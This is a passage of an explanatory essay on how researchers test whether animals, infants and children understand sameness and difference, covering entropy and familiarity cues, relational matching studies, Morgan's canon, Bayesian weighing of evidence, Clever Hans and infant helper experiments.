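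Oddity cannot explain the results with 16 different icons, where no single icon is the odd one out. Pigeons seem to use whichever cue is available, so ruling out entropy does not rule out oddity. With only two items, an oddity rule gives no answer, since neither item is odder than the other. Pairs would therefore have been a useful test, but Cook and his colleagues did not include them.

### Familiarity in honeybees

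Entropy and oddity are features of a whole display, so showing the items one after another might avoid them. Giurfa and colleagues did this with honeybees in 2001. A free-flying bee saw a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, flew in, and found a different stimulus at each arm. The arm whose stimulus matched the sample led to sugar solution.

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews experiments in which bees learned to choose the stimulus that matched one they had just seen or smelled. Bees trained with blue and yellow could then match vertical and horizontal stripes, and bees trained with the stripes could match the colours. Bees could also transfer matching between odours and colours. A separate group learned to choose the stimulus that did not match. Bees do this with a brain of about one cubic millimetre and fewer than a million neurons.

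Training the bees took about 60 trials, compared with three for a simple association between a stimulus and food. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports average accuracy of around 75 percent with both trained and new stimuli. The bees received no sugar in the transfer tests, so learning during those tests is unlikely to explain their accuracy with new stimuli. Stimulus generalization is also an unlikely explanation, because stripes look nothing like blue or yellow.

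Critics also suggested that flower constancy, the tendency of foraging bees to keep visiting one kind of flower, might make the bees choose whatever they had just seen. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on food, and the sample at the entrance never provided any. The habit also would not explain how other bees learned to choose the stimulus that did not match.

These arguments do not rule out familiarity in a more basic sense. On every trial, one arm shows something the bee saw a moment ago and the other shows something it did not. If the bee's brain responds more weakly to a repeated stimulus, the bee can learn to approach or avoid whatever causes the weaker response. Cope and colleagues built a computer model of part of the bee's brain to show that this could work.

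The model works in the following steps:

1. The sample excites some of 5,000 simulated Kenyon cells. In a real bee, these are neurons in the mushroom bodies, brain structures involved in learning about smells and sights. Blue excites one set of cells and yellow another.
2. When the bee meets the sample again in one of the arms, the same cells respond at only 0.7 times their earlier strength. Recordings from real bees show drops of up to 50 percent for repeated stimuli.
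3. The Kenyon cells pass their activity to a few inhibitory neurons, which add it up and respond only if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a new stimulus produces a total of 100, a repeated one produces 70, and the threshold is 80. Only the new stimulus activates the inhibitory neurons.
4. The inhibitory neurons suppress the output neurons for "go", which make the bee enter the arm in front of it. The bee is then less likely to enter an arm with a new stimulus.
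5. The result of each visit changes the strength of this suppression.

In the simpler of two versions of the model, the strength of the connection from the inhibitory neurons to "go" changes by

Δw = −λ(R − R_b)

whenever the neurons on both sides of it are active. R is 1 if the bee finds sugar and 0 if it does not, λ sets the speed of learning, and R_b is a baseline. Cope and colleagues set λ to 0.03 and R_b to 2/3.

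If a bee learning to match enters the non-matching arm, it finds no sugar and the connection grows by 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02, so the next non-matching stimulus will suppress "go" a little more. If it enters the matching arm, the inhibitory neurons are silent and the connection does not change, so this pathway changes only after mistakes. If a bee learning to choose the non-matching arm enters that arm, it finds sugar and the connection shrinks by 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01.

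The connection is not specific to blue or yellow. When the bee first sees stripes, the matching stripes in the arm again produce a weaker response than the others, so what the bee learned from colours applies immediately.

Cope and colleagues simulated 360 bees, each with different random wiring, and the results resembled those of real bees in both training and transfer. The fuller version of the model also learns about particular stimuli through direct connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons. Cope and colleagues switched off learning in each pathway to see which one produced the transfer. With learning only in the direct connections, the simulated bees did no better on new stimuli than with no learning at all, so the transfer depended on the inhibitory pathway.

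However, the modellers tuned the threshold so that new stimuli would pass it and repeated ones would not. The simulation therefore shows that such a circuit could produce the bees' behaviour, but not whether real bees solve the task this way.

One could conclude from the model that bees succeed without the concept, since merely noticing a weaker response does not seem to require any idea of sameness. Cope and colleagues instead read it as a proposal about how a bee learns the concept, though in "a rather limited form", and they question whether learning an abstract concept needs to be a higher cognitive process. Giurfa also welcomes the model as showing how a simple circuit can account for the bees' success.

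Finding a mechanism does not by itself discredit a concept. If people have a concept of sameness, some arrangement of neurons must produce it, and each neuron will do something simple. But one can still ask what the mechanism responds to when familiarity and sameness do not occur together.

It is fairly clear from the model that the circuit alone could let bees pass the test without representing the concept. The circuit follows the strength of the response to a stimulus, which merely accompanies sameness in the maze. Suppose a bee sees both blue and yellow just before it enters the maze, and then sees blue alone as the sample. If both colours have equally weakened the cells that respond to them, neither arm activates the inhibitory neurons and the circuit cannot distinguish the matching arm. A bee that remembered the sample could still choose blue. The circuit would also respond to a new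 stimulus as if it were a repeat if the stimulus were so faint that it produced little activity.

Real bees may do more than the model. In an experiment Giurfa describes, bees saw two or three items at the entrance and then chose the display with the same number of items, even when the colour, shape and arrangement were all new. The correct display did not simply repeat the sample, so many of the Kenyon cells it excited should have been fresh. The model could explain this result by familiarity only if it had cells that respond to number itself.

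The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Bees can hold a sample in memory for about five seconds, but the weakened response in their Kenyon cells lasts for several minutes. Cope and colleagues note that both the model and real bees can match only over fairly short delays. Yet if bees needed only the weakened response to remember the sample, they should manage delays much longer than five seconds. Something else must limit them, and they may use a different memory of the sample.

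### Counting differences

A low-level rule can be sophisticated. In 1981, Gillan and colleagues reported that Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words, could solve analogies. In one kind, a large blue triangle is to a small blue triangle as a large yellow crescent is to a small yellow crescent, because only the size changes within each pair.

Penn and colleagues recount that the primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh suggested Sarah might have solved these problems simply by matching features, and that Oden and colleagues then tested her more carefully, using figures that could differ in size, colour, shape and fill. Oden and colleagues found that she was tracking how many differences there were within each pair and ignoring what those differences were.

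Suppose the first pair differs in colour and shape. Three possible partners for it show why this was hard to notice:

| Differences in the second pair | Same kinds of difference? | Same number of differences? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | yes | yes |
| Size and fill | no | yes |
| Size only | no | no |

A subject that understands the analogy and a subject that counts changes will both accept the first partner and reject the third, so only the second partner distinguishes them. A person would say that a change of colour and shape is unlike a change of size and fill, but Sarah treated the two as equivalent.

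Her method works with any shapes, including ones she has never seen, so she could pass a transfer test by using it. If most of the wrong answers had happened to contain the wrong number of differences, she would also have scored high overall, and her method would have gone unnoticed. Oden and colleagues discovered it by varying the kinds of difference and their number separately, then examining the pattern of her choices.

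They argued that Sarah was still reasoning about relations between relations. The argument has some merit, because she had to find the differences within one pair and compare their number with the number in another. Penn and colleagues disagree because her method ignores the kind of relation each pair shows. Either way, her success with these shapes does not show that she understood the analogy as people do.

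### Gluing the objects together

Each of these explanations required its own test, which is a problem when nobody knows which cue a subject might be using. Walker and Gopnik (2017), in *Discriminating relational and perceptual judgments*, devised a control for many visual cues at once. They removed the relation between objects while keeping what the subject saw almost unchanged.

An experimenter showed each of 80 toddlers, aged 18 to 30 months, a box that seemed to play music when certain blocks were on top of it, though she worked it by remote control. Half of the children saw four pairs of separate blocks, each placed on the box twice. The box played for the two pairs of identical blocks but not for the two pairs of different blocks. The experimenter then held out two trays of new blocks, one with two identical blocks and one with two different blocks, and asked the child to point to the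 tray that would make the music play.

The other children saw the same demonstration, except that the two blocks in each pair were glued together to make a single object, some with matching halves and some with different halves. The two groups saw nearly identical things, with the same colours, edges, symmetry, overall variety and block positions, but the second group no longer saw two objects that could be the same as each other.

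Children who rely on how the blocks look as a whole should do equally well with separate and glued blocks, while children who have learned that the two objects must be the same should succeed only with separate blocks, because glued blocks form a single object. Of the children who saw separate blocks, 73 percent chose the identical pair, well above chance. Of those who saw glued blocks, 40 percent chose the object with matching halves, which was not reliably different from chance.

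Symmetry and other features of the overall appearance are therefore poor explanations of the toddlers' success, at least on their own. The result describes the group, so it does not show that each child understood sameness. Each child made only one choice, and 73 percent is about what we would see if 46 percent of the children knew the answer and the rest guessed.

Walker and Gopnik conclude that toddlers have a genuine concept of "same", but one version of the entropy explanation still fits their results. Suppose toddlers judge variety by comparing whole objects. Two identical blocks have an entropy of 0 and two different blocks have an entropy of 1 bit, so toddlers can tell the pairs apart. A glued block counts as one object, so its entropy is 0 whether or not its halves match. Toddlers who use this rule should succeed with separate blocks and guess with glued ones, which is what happened.

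In response to a related worry, Walker and Gopnik argue that a measure of variety should also cover the colours, edges and angles within a single object. They point out that pigeons are sensitive to variety even when they see icons one at a time. But those icons were still separate items, so this does not show that pigeons or toddlers measure variety within one object in the same way.

Walker and Gopnik suggest using the same control with infants and other animals. If an animal learned equally well from separate and glued objects, that would favour a perceptual explanation, though they acknowledge that the animal might be reasoning differently in the two cases. If it succeeded only with separate objects, as the toddlers did, it might still be judging how varied they were. Mixed displays of separate blocks, like the icon displays Young and Wasserman showed to pigeons, could help test this.

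## Testing relations between relations and use across tasks

Someone who has the concept of sameness can see that two identical cups have something in common with two identical shoes. They can also reason with the concept. If they know that two closed boxes hold the same thing and find a nut in one, they know there is a nut in the other. An animal could pass every test described so far without being able to do either. Comparative psychologists have mostly studied the first ability, using relational matching-to-sample.

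### Matching one pair to another

Suppose the sample is a card with two crosses, and the choices are a card with two circles and a card with a triangle and a square. The circles are correct because both cards show two identical shapes. On another trial, the sample shows a star and a heart, so the triangle and square are correct. No shape on the sample appears on either choice, so matching individual shapes cannot identify the correct card.

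Premack designed the task because an animal can solve ordinary matching by remembering the sample and picking it when it reappears. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017) explain his reasoning in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*. When no item from the sample reappears among the choices, the animal must represent the sample with an internal symbol that means "same" or "different", do the same for each choice, and pick the choice whose symbol matches. Premack also regarded the task as a simple analogy, in which cross is to cross as circle is to circle.

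Early results led Premack to conclude that a language, or something like one, gives an animal a code for relations that it otherwise lacks. *Learning same and different relations* (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Sarah, whose plastic tokens included one for "same" and one for "different", made no mistakes. Four other chimpanzees with a similar upbringing but no tokens were still at chance after 180 trials with feedback. Rhesus monkeys that had already learned a same/different task did no better than chance after more than 10,000 trials of relational matching.

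### Baboons and smaller samples

In *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001) gave two baboons an easier version of the task, with 16 icons in each display. The baboons learned to match a display whose icons were all identical to another such display made of other icons, and to do the same when the icons in each display were all different. They could also do this with new icons. By Premack's reasoning, the baboons had symbols for both relations.

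The experimenters then reduced the sample from 16 icons to 2. Penn and colleagues report that the baboons did as well as before when the two icons were identical but fell to chance when they were different. The change hardly affected two people who took the same test. Entropy explains the baboons' pattern, as it did the pigeons', because reducing the number of icons lowers entropy only when the icons are different, here from 4 bits to 1.

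Animals tend to perceive quantities on a logarithmic scale, which stretches small amounts and compresses large ones, so Hochmann and colleagues use log(entropy + 1). On that scale, the 1 bit of entropy in two different icons is 43 percent (log 2 / log 5) of the way from 0 to 4 bits, close enough to the middle for a baboon to be nearly guessing. On a linear scale, 1 bit is only a quarter of the way, so the baboons should have treated two different icons as "same" and done even worse, scoring well below 50 percent.

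The two people's results are weaker evidence of a difference between species. Hochmann and colleagues point out that their choices with mixed samples changed gradually as entropy rose, much like the baboons'. But in a similar task with 98 adults, Hochmann's group found no sign that anyone relied on entropy.

Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested whether baboons match displays by their amount of variety or by the categories "same" and "different". Eight baboons and eight people learned to match displays of four shapes that were either all identical (entropy of 0 bits) or all different (2 bits). The experimenters then added mixed samples, such as AAAB and AABB. An animal that compares variety should usually match AAAB to the identical shapes, because its entropy is nearer to 0 than to 2, and should guess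 on AABB, which is exactly halfway. Both baboons and people chose "different" more often than chance on every type of mixed sample. Flemming and colleagues conclude that baboons, like people, match by category.

That conclusion depends on the scale. The table shows how far each mixed sample lies from "same" (0 percent) towards "different" (100 percent):

| Sample | Entropy | Plain scale | Logarithmic scale |
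|---|---|---|---|
| AAAB | 0.81 bits | 41% | 54% |
| AABB | 1.00 bits | 50% | 63% |
| AABC | 1.50 bits | 75% | 83% |

On the logarithmic scale, all three mixed samples are nearer to "different", so a baboon that compared variety should also have chosen "different" more often than not. The baboons chose "different" more often for AABC than for AAAB or AABB, as we would expect if they compared variety but not if they used an all-or-nothing category. The people showed no reliable difference between the mixed samples. Variety therefore remains a good explanation of the baboons' choices.

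### Crows trained on identity matching

An animal that gets food for thousands of correct relational matches may learn to make them in a way that has little to do with the relation. *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem with two hooded crows. Before they saw any pairs, the crows learned ordinary matching by colour, shape and number of items, and could then match by size without further training.

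Each test session had 36 identity trials, in which one choice repeated the relevant features of the sample, and 12 relational trials, in which neither did. The crows got mealworms only for the correct choice on identity trials but for either choice on relational trials, so they could not learn the relational answer from the food. The experimenters ran eight sessions with pairs that matched or differed in size, then eight with shape and eight with colour.

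In the first session of each kind, the crows chose the relational match on 56 of 72 trials, or 78 percent. They were right on 73 percent of the identity trials in those sessions, so having a physical match to look for gave them no advantage. Across all sessions, their relational scores ranged from 61 percent for one crow with colour to 77 percent for the other with shape.

The identity trials may have helped the crows more than their scores suggest. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, note that a choice that repeats the sample pair also shows the same relation. Three quarters of the trials therefore rewarded choices that matched the sample in both items and relation. Children do better at relational matching after this kind of practice.

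Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, raise several doubts about the procedure, which was not automated. The experimenter could not see the crow and judged its choice by sound, and the paper reports no check by a second observer, so a quick crow might have switched cups unnoticed. They also suggest that the crows could hear or smell the live mealworms. That might have helped in identity training, but both cups held mealworms on relational trials, so the worms could not have revealed the match. Another complaint is that repeating trials may have inflated the scores, but the experimenter repeated a trial only when the crow had made no choice, so a crow that chose wrongly did not get a second try.

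Dymond and Stewart discuss an objection from the psychologist Jennifer Vonk that is harder to answer. A crow might see each card as a single pattern and notice only whether it contains one colour or two. If the sample has one colour, the crow could choose the card with one colour without treating the items as separate things or comparing them. Vonk suggested further tests that vary how many features the sample shares with each choice. Dymond and Stewart give the example of a sample with two different shapes in the same colour, shown with choices that differ in both shape and colour.

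Two parrots also succeeded after similar training, getting 72 percent of relational trials right in their first session. Many other animals have learned identity matching and then failed at relational matching. In a later review, Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues (2021) suggest that the crows and parrots did better because their identity training was more varied. An animal that matches by colour, then shape, then number has to learn that the basis for a match can change.

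### Ducklings that imprinted on a relation

Ducklings learn what to follow without food rewards. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) showed newly hatched mallards either a pair of identical objects or a pair of different ones, then tested them with new objects. Lifelines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings followed the relation they had imprinted on when the pairs matched or differed in shape, and 45 of 66 did when the pairs matched or differed in colour. Martinho and Kacelnik conclude that even imprinting involves "abstract, conceptual reasoning".

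Both figures come to 68 percent. If every duckling had chosen at random, a result at least this good would happen about once in 100 experiments with shape and once in 400 with colour. A general preference for identical pairs would not explain the result either, because it would lead the ducklings that had imprinted on pairs of different objects to the wrong pair. But the totals combine the two groups, so they do not show that both groups learned. In a comment in *Science*, Hupé (2017) argued that a statistically more robust analysis called the conclusions into question.

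Even if the result holds, it does not establish what the ducklings learned, since they could have imprinted on low or high variety.

### Reducing each display to one quantity

Penn and colleagues turn this kind of doubt into a general argument. They hold that same/different tasks and relational matching "lack the power, even in principle" to show that an animal understands sameness as a relation. On a trial with the sample AA and the choices BB and CD, an animal could proceed as follows:

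1. Estimate how varied the sample is. AA has no variety, so the result is "low".
2. Estimate how varied each choice is. BB is low and CD is high.
3. Choose the display that is also low.

After the first two steps, the animal has replaced each relation with a single number. It can then do the task by comparing the two numbers, as it might compare the brightness of two lamps, without needing to know which items it saw or how they were related. The task therefore doesn't require the animal to represent a relation between relations.

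The argument applies to Vonk's crow, which reduces each card to one colour or two, and to the duckling that follows low variety. It also applies to animals that succeed with pairs after very long training. Fagot and Thompson reported in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems* that 6 of 29 baboons learned the task without symbols after more than 15,000 trials, and 5 of the 6 could do it with new items. Hochmann and colleagues suggest that so much practice may have sharpened the baboons' sense of variety until they could tell 0 bits from 1.

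Penn and colleagues set two conditions for crediting an animal with the concept of sameness. Its grasp of sameness must not depend on any particular cue, such as entropy, oddity or whether something is edible, and the animal must be able to use that grasp in a variety of further inferences.

Penn and colleagues' main example of an animal that fails these conditions is the baboons in an experiment by Bovet and Vauclair. The baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and also learned to sort objects into food and not food. They then had to combine the two skills, treating a pair as "same" if both objects were food or neither was. On average, they needed 14,576 further trials to reach 80 percent correct with new pairs. Penn and colleagues argue that the baboons should not have needed so many if they had understood what the two kinds of sameness had in common.

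That is a reasonable reading, but the earlier training may also have interfered. An apple and a banana are both food but look different, so a baboon that had learned to judge such pairs "different" would have to unlearn that response before it could learn the new task. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the number of trials needed by baboons that had never done the appearance-based task. If both groups took equally long, that would suggest that the first task had taught the trained baboons nothing they could use in the second.

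Penn and colleagues would find analogies more convincing if the items played different roles, as when a key opens a padlock and a can opener opens a tin. Measuring how varied each pair is would not reveal this similarity. The chimpanzee Sarah reportedly solved such problems, but nobody has repeated the result, and she already knew the objects well.

### What symbols and comparison add

Gentner and colleagues argue that animals and children can learn abstract relations by comparing examples, and that symbols help them keep and reuse what they have learned. In one experiment they describe, four chimpanzees that had learned symbols for identical and different pairs passed a relational matching task within 32 to 96 trials. A fifth chimpanzee, which had not learned the symbols, failed to reach the 75 percent criterion in 128 trials. Three-year-olds who learned to label pairs as same or different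 also passed a version of the task in which every sample was an identical pair. Children of that age had failed this version without the labels.

Symbols may simplify the task by reducing it to ordinary matching. A chimpanzee that thinks of the same token when it sees two crosses and when it sees two circles only has to match the tokens, which stand for the relation between the shapes.

Kroupin and Carey argue that learning such symbols, and using them with new objects, requires the kind of representation that Penn and colleagues say animals lack. But a chimpanzee could attach a token to low variety as easily as to sameness. Symbol training shows that the animal can learn a label for whatever it detects, but doesn't show what it detects.

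The one-quantity account has more difficulty explaining the answers of a parrot called Alex. When shown a pink plastic elephant and a brown plastic giraffe and asked what was the same, he could answer "material", although he did not know the words "plastic", "pink" or "elephant". He could not have worked out which feature matched from a single measure of how varied the pair was. He would have needed to judge colour, shape and material separately and report which one did not differ. His answers nearly meet the requirement of independence from any particular cue, though they come from one bird with unusual training.

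Comparison can also help without symbols. Gentner and colleagues describe seven-month-old infants who saw a series of identical pairs and then looked longer at a new pair whose two items differed. Infant chimpanzees that had played with two identical toys also spent longer with a new pair of different toys, yet the same chimpanzees failed relational matching. Gentner and colleagues suggest that a series of examples lets a subject pick up a relation temporarily, whereas relational matching requires it to have the relation ready for use. A subject may be sensitive to sameness in one task and unable to use it in another.

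### How children change

Hochmann and colleagues gave preschool children both the 16-icon version and the version with pairs. The children's only training was eight trials with feedback before the test.

| Age | Correct with 16 icons | Correct with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | not tested in this version |
| 4 | 86% | 54% (chance) |
| 5 | not tested in this version | 71% |

The average score for five-year-olds tested with pairs does not show how sharply the children differed. Seven of the 24 got all eight test trials right, while the others were not reliably above chance. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nearly all the answers from children with perfect scores mentioned that the pictures on each card were the same or different, but none of the other children's answers did.

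Three-year-olds behaved much more like baboons. After training with 16 icons, they were at chance both with pairs and when distinguishing 16 identical icons from 13 identical icons plus 3 different ones (entropies of 0 bits and about 1 bit). Yet about half of three-year-olds understand the words "same" and "different" for pairs. Hochmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the words do not simply mean low and high variety, because children can apply them correctly where their sense of variety seems too coarse to help.

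This is some of the best evidence that sameness and variety are separate in people. It assumes that the children failed the matching task because they could not detect the difference in variety, rather than because they were attending to something else. Their success with 0 and 4 bits makes this more plausible, since they evidently understood the task.

Almost all four-year-olds understand the words "same" and "different", but only 1 of the 24 in the experiment got every test trial with pairs right. The others had a concept that would have solved the problem but did not apply it.

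### When failure is a wrong guess

Kroupin and Carey distinguish several reasons why a subject might fail a relational matching task. It may be unable to represent sameness, or unable to hold two relations in mind at once. It may be able to form the concept but lack the experience needed to do so. Or it may already have the concept but guess that the task is about something else, such as colour. Only the first two are lasting incapacities, and a low score does not distinguish them from the others.

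To show that wrong guesses can matter, Kroupin and Carey tested adults, who certainly have the concept. With standard pairs and no feedback, adults chose the relational match 96 percent of the time. The experimenters then made another answer tempting. The sample still showed two identical objects, but one choice now paired a copy of that object with a different object, while the other showed two new identical objects. Adults now chose the relational match only 56 percent of the time.

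In another version, all the objects in a trial had the same shape and colour and differed only in size. The choice had the same structure as before, but relational matches rose to 93 percent. Many adults had apparently been matching by shape or colour and switched to the relation once those features no longer helped.

Adults who did eight practice trials with no correct answer later made more relational matches than adults who had not practised. On each trial, the experimenters selected one of the two choices at random, told people they were wrong if they picked it, and gave no feedback if they picked the other. The practice cannot have taught them what sameness is. Kroupin and Carey think it discouraged them from relying on shape and colour.

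Choosing the copied object was not exactly a mistake, since the instructions did not say what kind of match to look for. These experiments show that a monkey's chance performance is weak evidence that it lacks the concept, though they do not show that it has the concept. Adults can do badly even when there is a correct answer. In an experiment by Castro and Wasserman, 52 percent of college students failed to learn a two-item same/different task within 48 trials with feedback.

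### Whether the two conditions are too strict

Penn and colleagues are right that tests using pairs can't distinguish an animal that has the concept from one that only has a sharp enough sense of variety. Both will make the same choices, however many new pairs an experimenter uses.

Relational matching can also be tested across senses. An animal might hear two identical tones and have to choose two identical pictures. A measure of visual variety wouldn't help, but the animal could still succeed with a measure of variety that covered both sights and sounds. The more kinds of thing such a measure covers, though, the less it differs from a concept of sameness.

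A fairer standard is that an animal should keep succeeding when the experimenter removes each likely cue in turn. Requiring literal independence from any particular cue would be too strict, because people also detect sameness through colour, shape or sound on any given occasion. No animal in these experiments has passed a full set of cue-removal tests, though Alex's answers about colour, shape and material partly meet this standard.

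A better test of whether the animal has retained the relation is whether it can use the relation to infer something else. Knowing only that a pair has low variety is not enough to infer that the second box holds a nut. The animal has to keep track of both boxes and how they are related. Animals have done poorly on some related tests. Dymond and Stewart describe a 1982 experiment in which rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children learned to choose red after a horizontal line and green after a vertical one. When the experimenters showed a colour and offered the lines, only the children reliably chose the correct line.

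This condition is too strict if it requires a subject to use the concept wherever it would help, because most four-year-olds and many of the adults Kroupin and Carey tested would fail. A more reasonable test is whether a subject can use the concept in some new task after a little practice, with people given the same task for comparison. The condition applies to claims that an animal reasons with sameness, but not to claims that it can only tell identical pairs from different ones.

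Wright and Kelly suggest an experiment of this kind with ducks. Imprinting lasts for life, so ducks that had imprinted on a relation could take the usual same/different task as adults, alongside ducks that had imprinted on a single object or on their mother. If the early experience with pairs helped them learn the task, that would be evidence that they could use the relation in a new task. The ducks might instead favour "same" or "different" regardless of the pictures, depending on which kind of pair they had followed as ducklings.

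## Deciding between a concept and a simpler explanation

Even after careful testing, a concept and a simpler cue may both explain everything an animal has done. Many comparative psychologists then apply Morgan's canon, which Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, a researcher should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour. For example, a researcher would treat a pigeon that sorts displays correctly as judging how varied they are, until an experiment showed that variety could not explain its choices.

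### The case for and against Morgan's canon

One reason to adopt the canon is that people see minds too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes. Almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. The canon counteracts this habit by favouring lower explanations, though it may overcorrect. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people also overestimate their own abilities, and so hold animals to a standard that humans may not meet.

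Others defend Morgan's canon by arguing that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Morgan rejected simplicity as a criterion. He reasoned that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer, so an animal is more likely to have lower ones.

Another problem with appealing to simplicity is that researchers disagree about what makes a mental process simple. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* lists nine definitions and shows that they conflict. In 2020, for instance, biologists reported two puffins that appeared to scratch themselves with sticks. Critics thought it simpler to suppose that a puffin playing with a stick had scratched itself by accident, since many birds play with objects and few use tools. But puffins already choose and handle materials when they build nests, so one could also argue that using a stick as a tool requires no new ability.

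Irina Mikhalevich points out that associative learning, in which an animal links a stimulus or action with an outcome, may seem common across the animal kingdom partly because researchers credit animals with it whenever it fits the data. Its apparent prevalence is therefore also not enough reason to prefer it as an explanation. Another argument for preferring it is that an animal is less likely to have two abilities than one. That is true, but the choice is between an animal that has associative learning and a higher ability, and one that has associative learning without the higher ability. Logic alone does not make either more likely.

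Some researchers call the simpler explanation, such as associative learning, the "null hypothesis", which suggests that everyone must accept it until someone refutes it. In statistics, a null hypothesis has this status because of how experimenters design the test and calculate the result. An explanation based on associative learning doesn't have this status, so its supporters also need to give reasons for it.

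Voudouris concludes that researchers should use simplicity to help them think of rival explanations, but not to choose between them or to set how much evidence each one needs. Rival explanations are hard to think of. For example, scrub jays that have eaten their fill of one food will search the places where they hid another, which suggests that they remember what they hid and where. Psychologists had studied memory in food-storing birds for at least two decades before Brea, Clayton and Gerstner published a detailed alternative in 2023. They built one computer model that replays past events when deciding where to hide food, and another that only strengthens or weakens its preference for each place. Both models could account for the results of 28 experiments. Having the second model lets researchers look for an experiment where the two models' predictions differ, but its simplicity does not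 make it more likely to be right.

This seems the right use of the canon, although knowledge about a species can make one explanation more probable before any test, as Morgan thought. How strong this initial advantage is depends on the evidence about that species, and a good enough test can outweigh it.

### How far a test should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that an animal has the concept rather than relying on a particular rival cue:

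odds after = odds before × P(result if concept) / P(result if rival)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose an animal with the concept would pass a test with probability 0.9, and an animal using the rival cue would pass with probability 0.85. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. If the rival cue would produce a pass with probability only 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds by 9. The table shows what this means for a sceptic and for someone undecided:

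| Belief in the concept before the test | After a pass (0.9 against 0.85) | After a pass (0.9 against 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 51% | 90% |

Both people learn almost nothing from the animal's pass on the weaker test. Thirty-nine such passes would have as much effect as one pass on the stronger test, but only if the results were independent. Such results usually are not independent, because a cue that gets an animal through one test will probably get it through the next test of the same kind.

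For the pigeons that judged variety, displays of 16 new icons were a weak test and a display of two different icons was a strong one. Experimenters rarely know the exact probabilities, but they can ask before a test whether the rival explanation predicts failure. The calculation also compares only the explanations that someone has thought of, so a large ratio against one rival does not rule out others.

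### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, passed one strong test before failing the decisive ones. Melanie Mitchell recounts the case as a model for AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he also appeared to read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music.

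Observers first suspected that Hans's trainer was secretly signalling the answers to the horse. But Hans could also perform when the trainer was absent, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The trainer's absence was good evidence against a hoax, since a horse that depended on the trainer's signals should have failed. However, anyone else who knew the answer could still have been giving it away unintentionally.

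The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested that possibility by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and by keeping him from seeing the questioner's face. A horse that could do arithmetic should have managed in both cases, but Hans failed in both. He had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

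Hiding the questioner's face would have given weaker evidence on its own, because a horse that cannot see the person talking to it might be confused or lose interest. When the questioner is visible but doesn't know the answer, the scene looks normal to the horse and only the useful cue is missing.

### Infants who reach for a helper

A longer dispute concerns whether infants recognise helping. Helping is an abstract concept, like harm, and reaching for a helper might also show that an infant values help. The dispute began in 2007, when Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a wooden circle with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill (described in Hamlin, 2015, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*). In some scenes a helper pushed the climber to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it to the bottom. When offered both characters, most infants reached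 for the helper.

To test whether infants might simply like upward movement, the experimenters replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants then showed no preference between the character that pushed the block up and the one that pushed it down.

Even with this control, nobody had tested whether it mattered that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped but not after being hindered. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, argued that infants had merely associated the helper with the bouncing, which they enjoyed watching. In their version, infants preferred the hinderer when the climber bounced only after being hindered, and chose the helper and hinderer about equally often when it bounced in both scenes.

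Hamlin replied that infants may not have understood what the climber in these new scenes wanted. In 2007 its eyes had pointed uphill, whereas the pupils in Scarf's version were loose and often pointed downhill. The 2015 experiments used both sets of videos, then two new sets that differed only in bouncing and gaze:

| Videos | Climber's eyes | Bounces after help? | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
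| Original, from 2007 | fixed uphill | yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's | loose | yes | 9 of 24 |
| New | fixed uphill | no | 19 of 25 |
| New | loose | yes | 12 of 25 |

The new videos are the better test because the older sets also differed in other ways, such as how fast the climber moved. If infants like bouncing, they should prefer the helper only in the last row. If they care about the climber's goal, they should prefer the helper when the eyes are fixed uphill, and they did.

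A rough calculation shows how strongly this favours the goal explanation. Suppose infants choose the helper 80 percent of the time when they have a reason to, and 50 percent of the time otherwise. The result without bouncing is then about 31 times as likely if infants care about the goal as if they like bouncing, and the result with loose eyes is about 530 times as likely.

However, infants might like to see an object move in the direction it is facing. That preference would explain all four rows even if infants had no concept of helping, and it would also fit the result with the eyeless block.

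The preference itself has also been hard to reproduce. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin and found that 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found no significant preference among hundreds of infants tested by 37 laboratories. The large ratios above rest on the assumption that one of two explanations for the preference was correct, so they could not show that the preference might be much weaker than the small experiments suggested, or absent.

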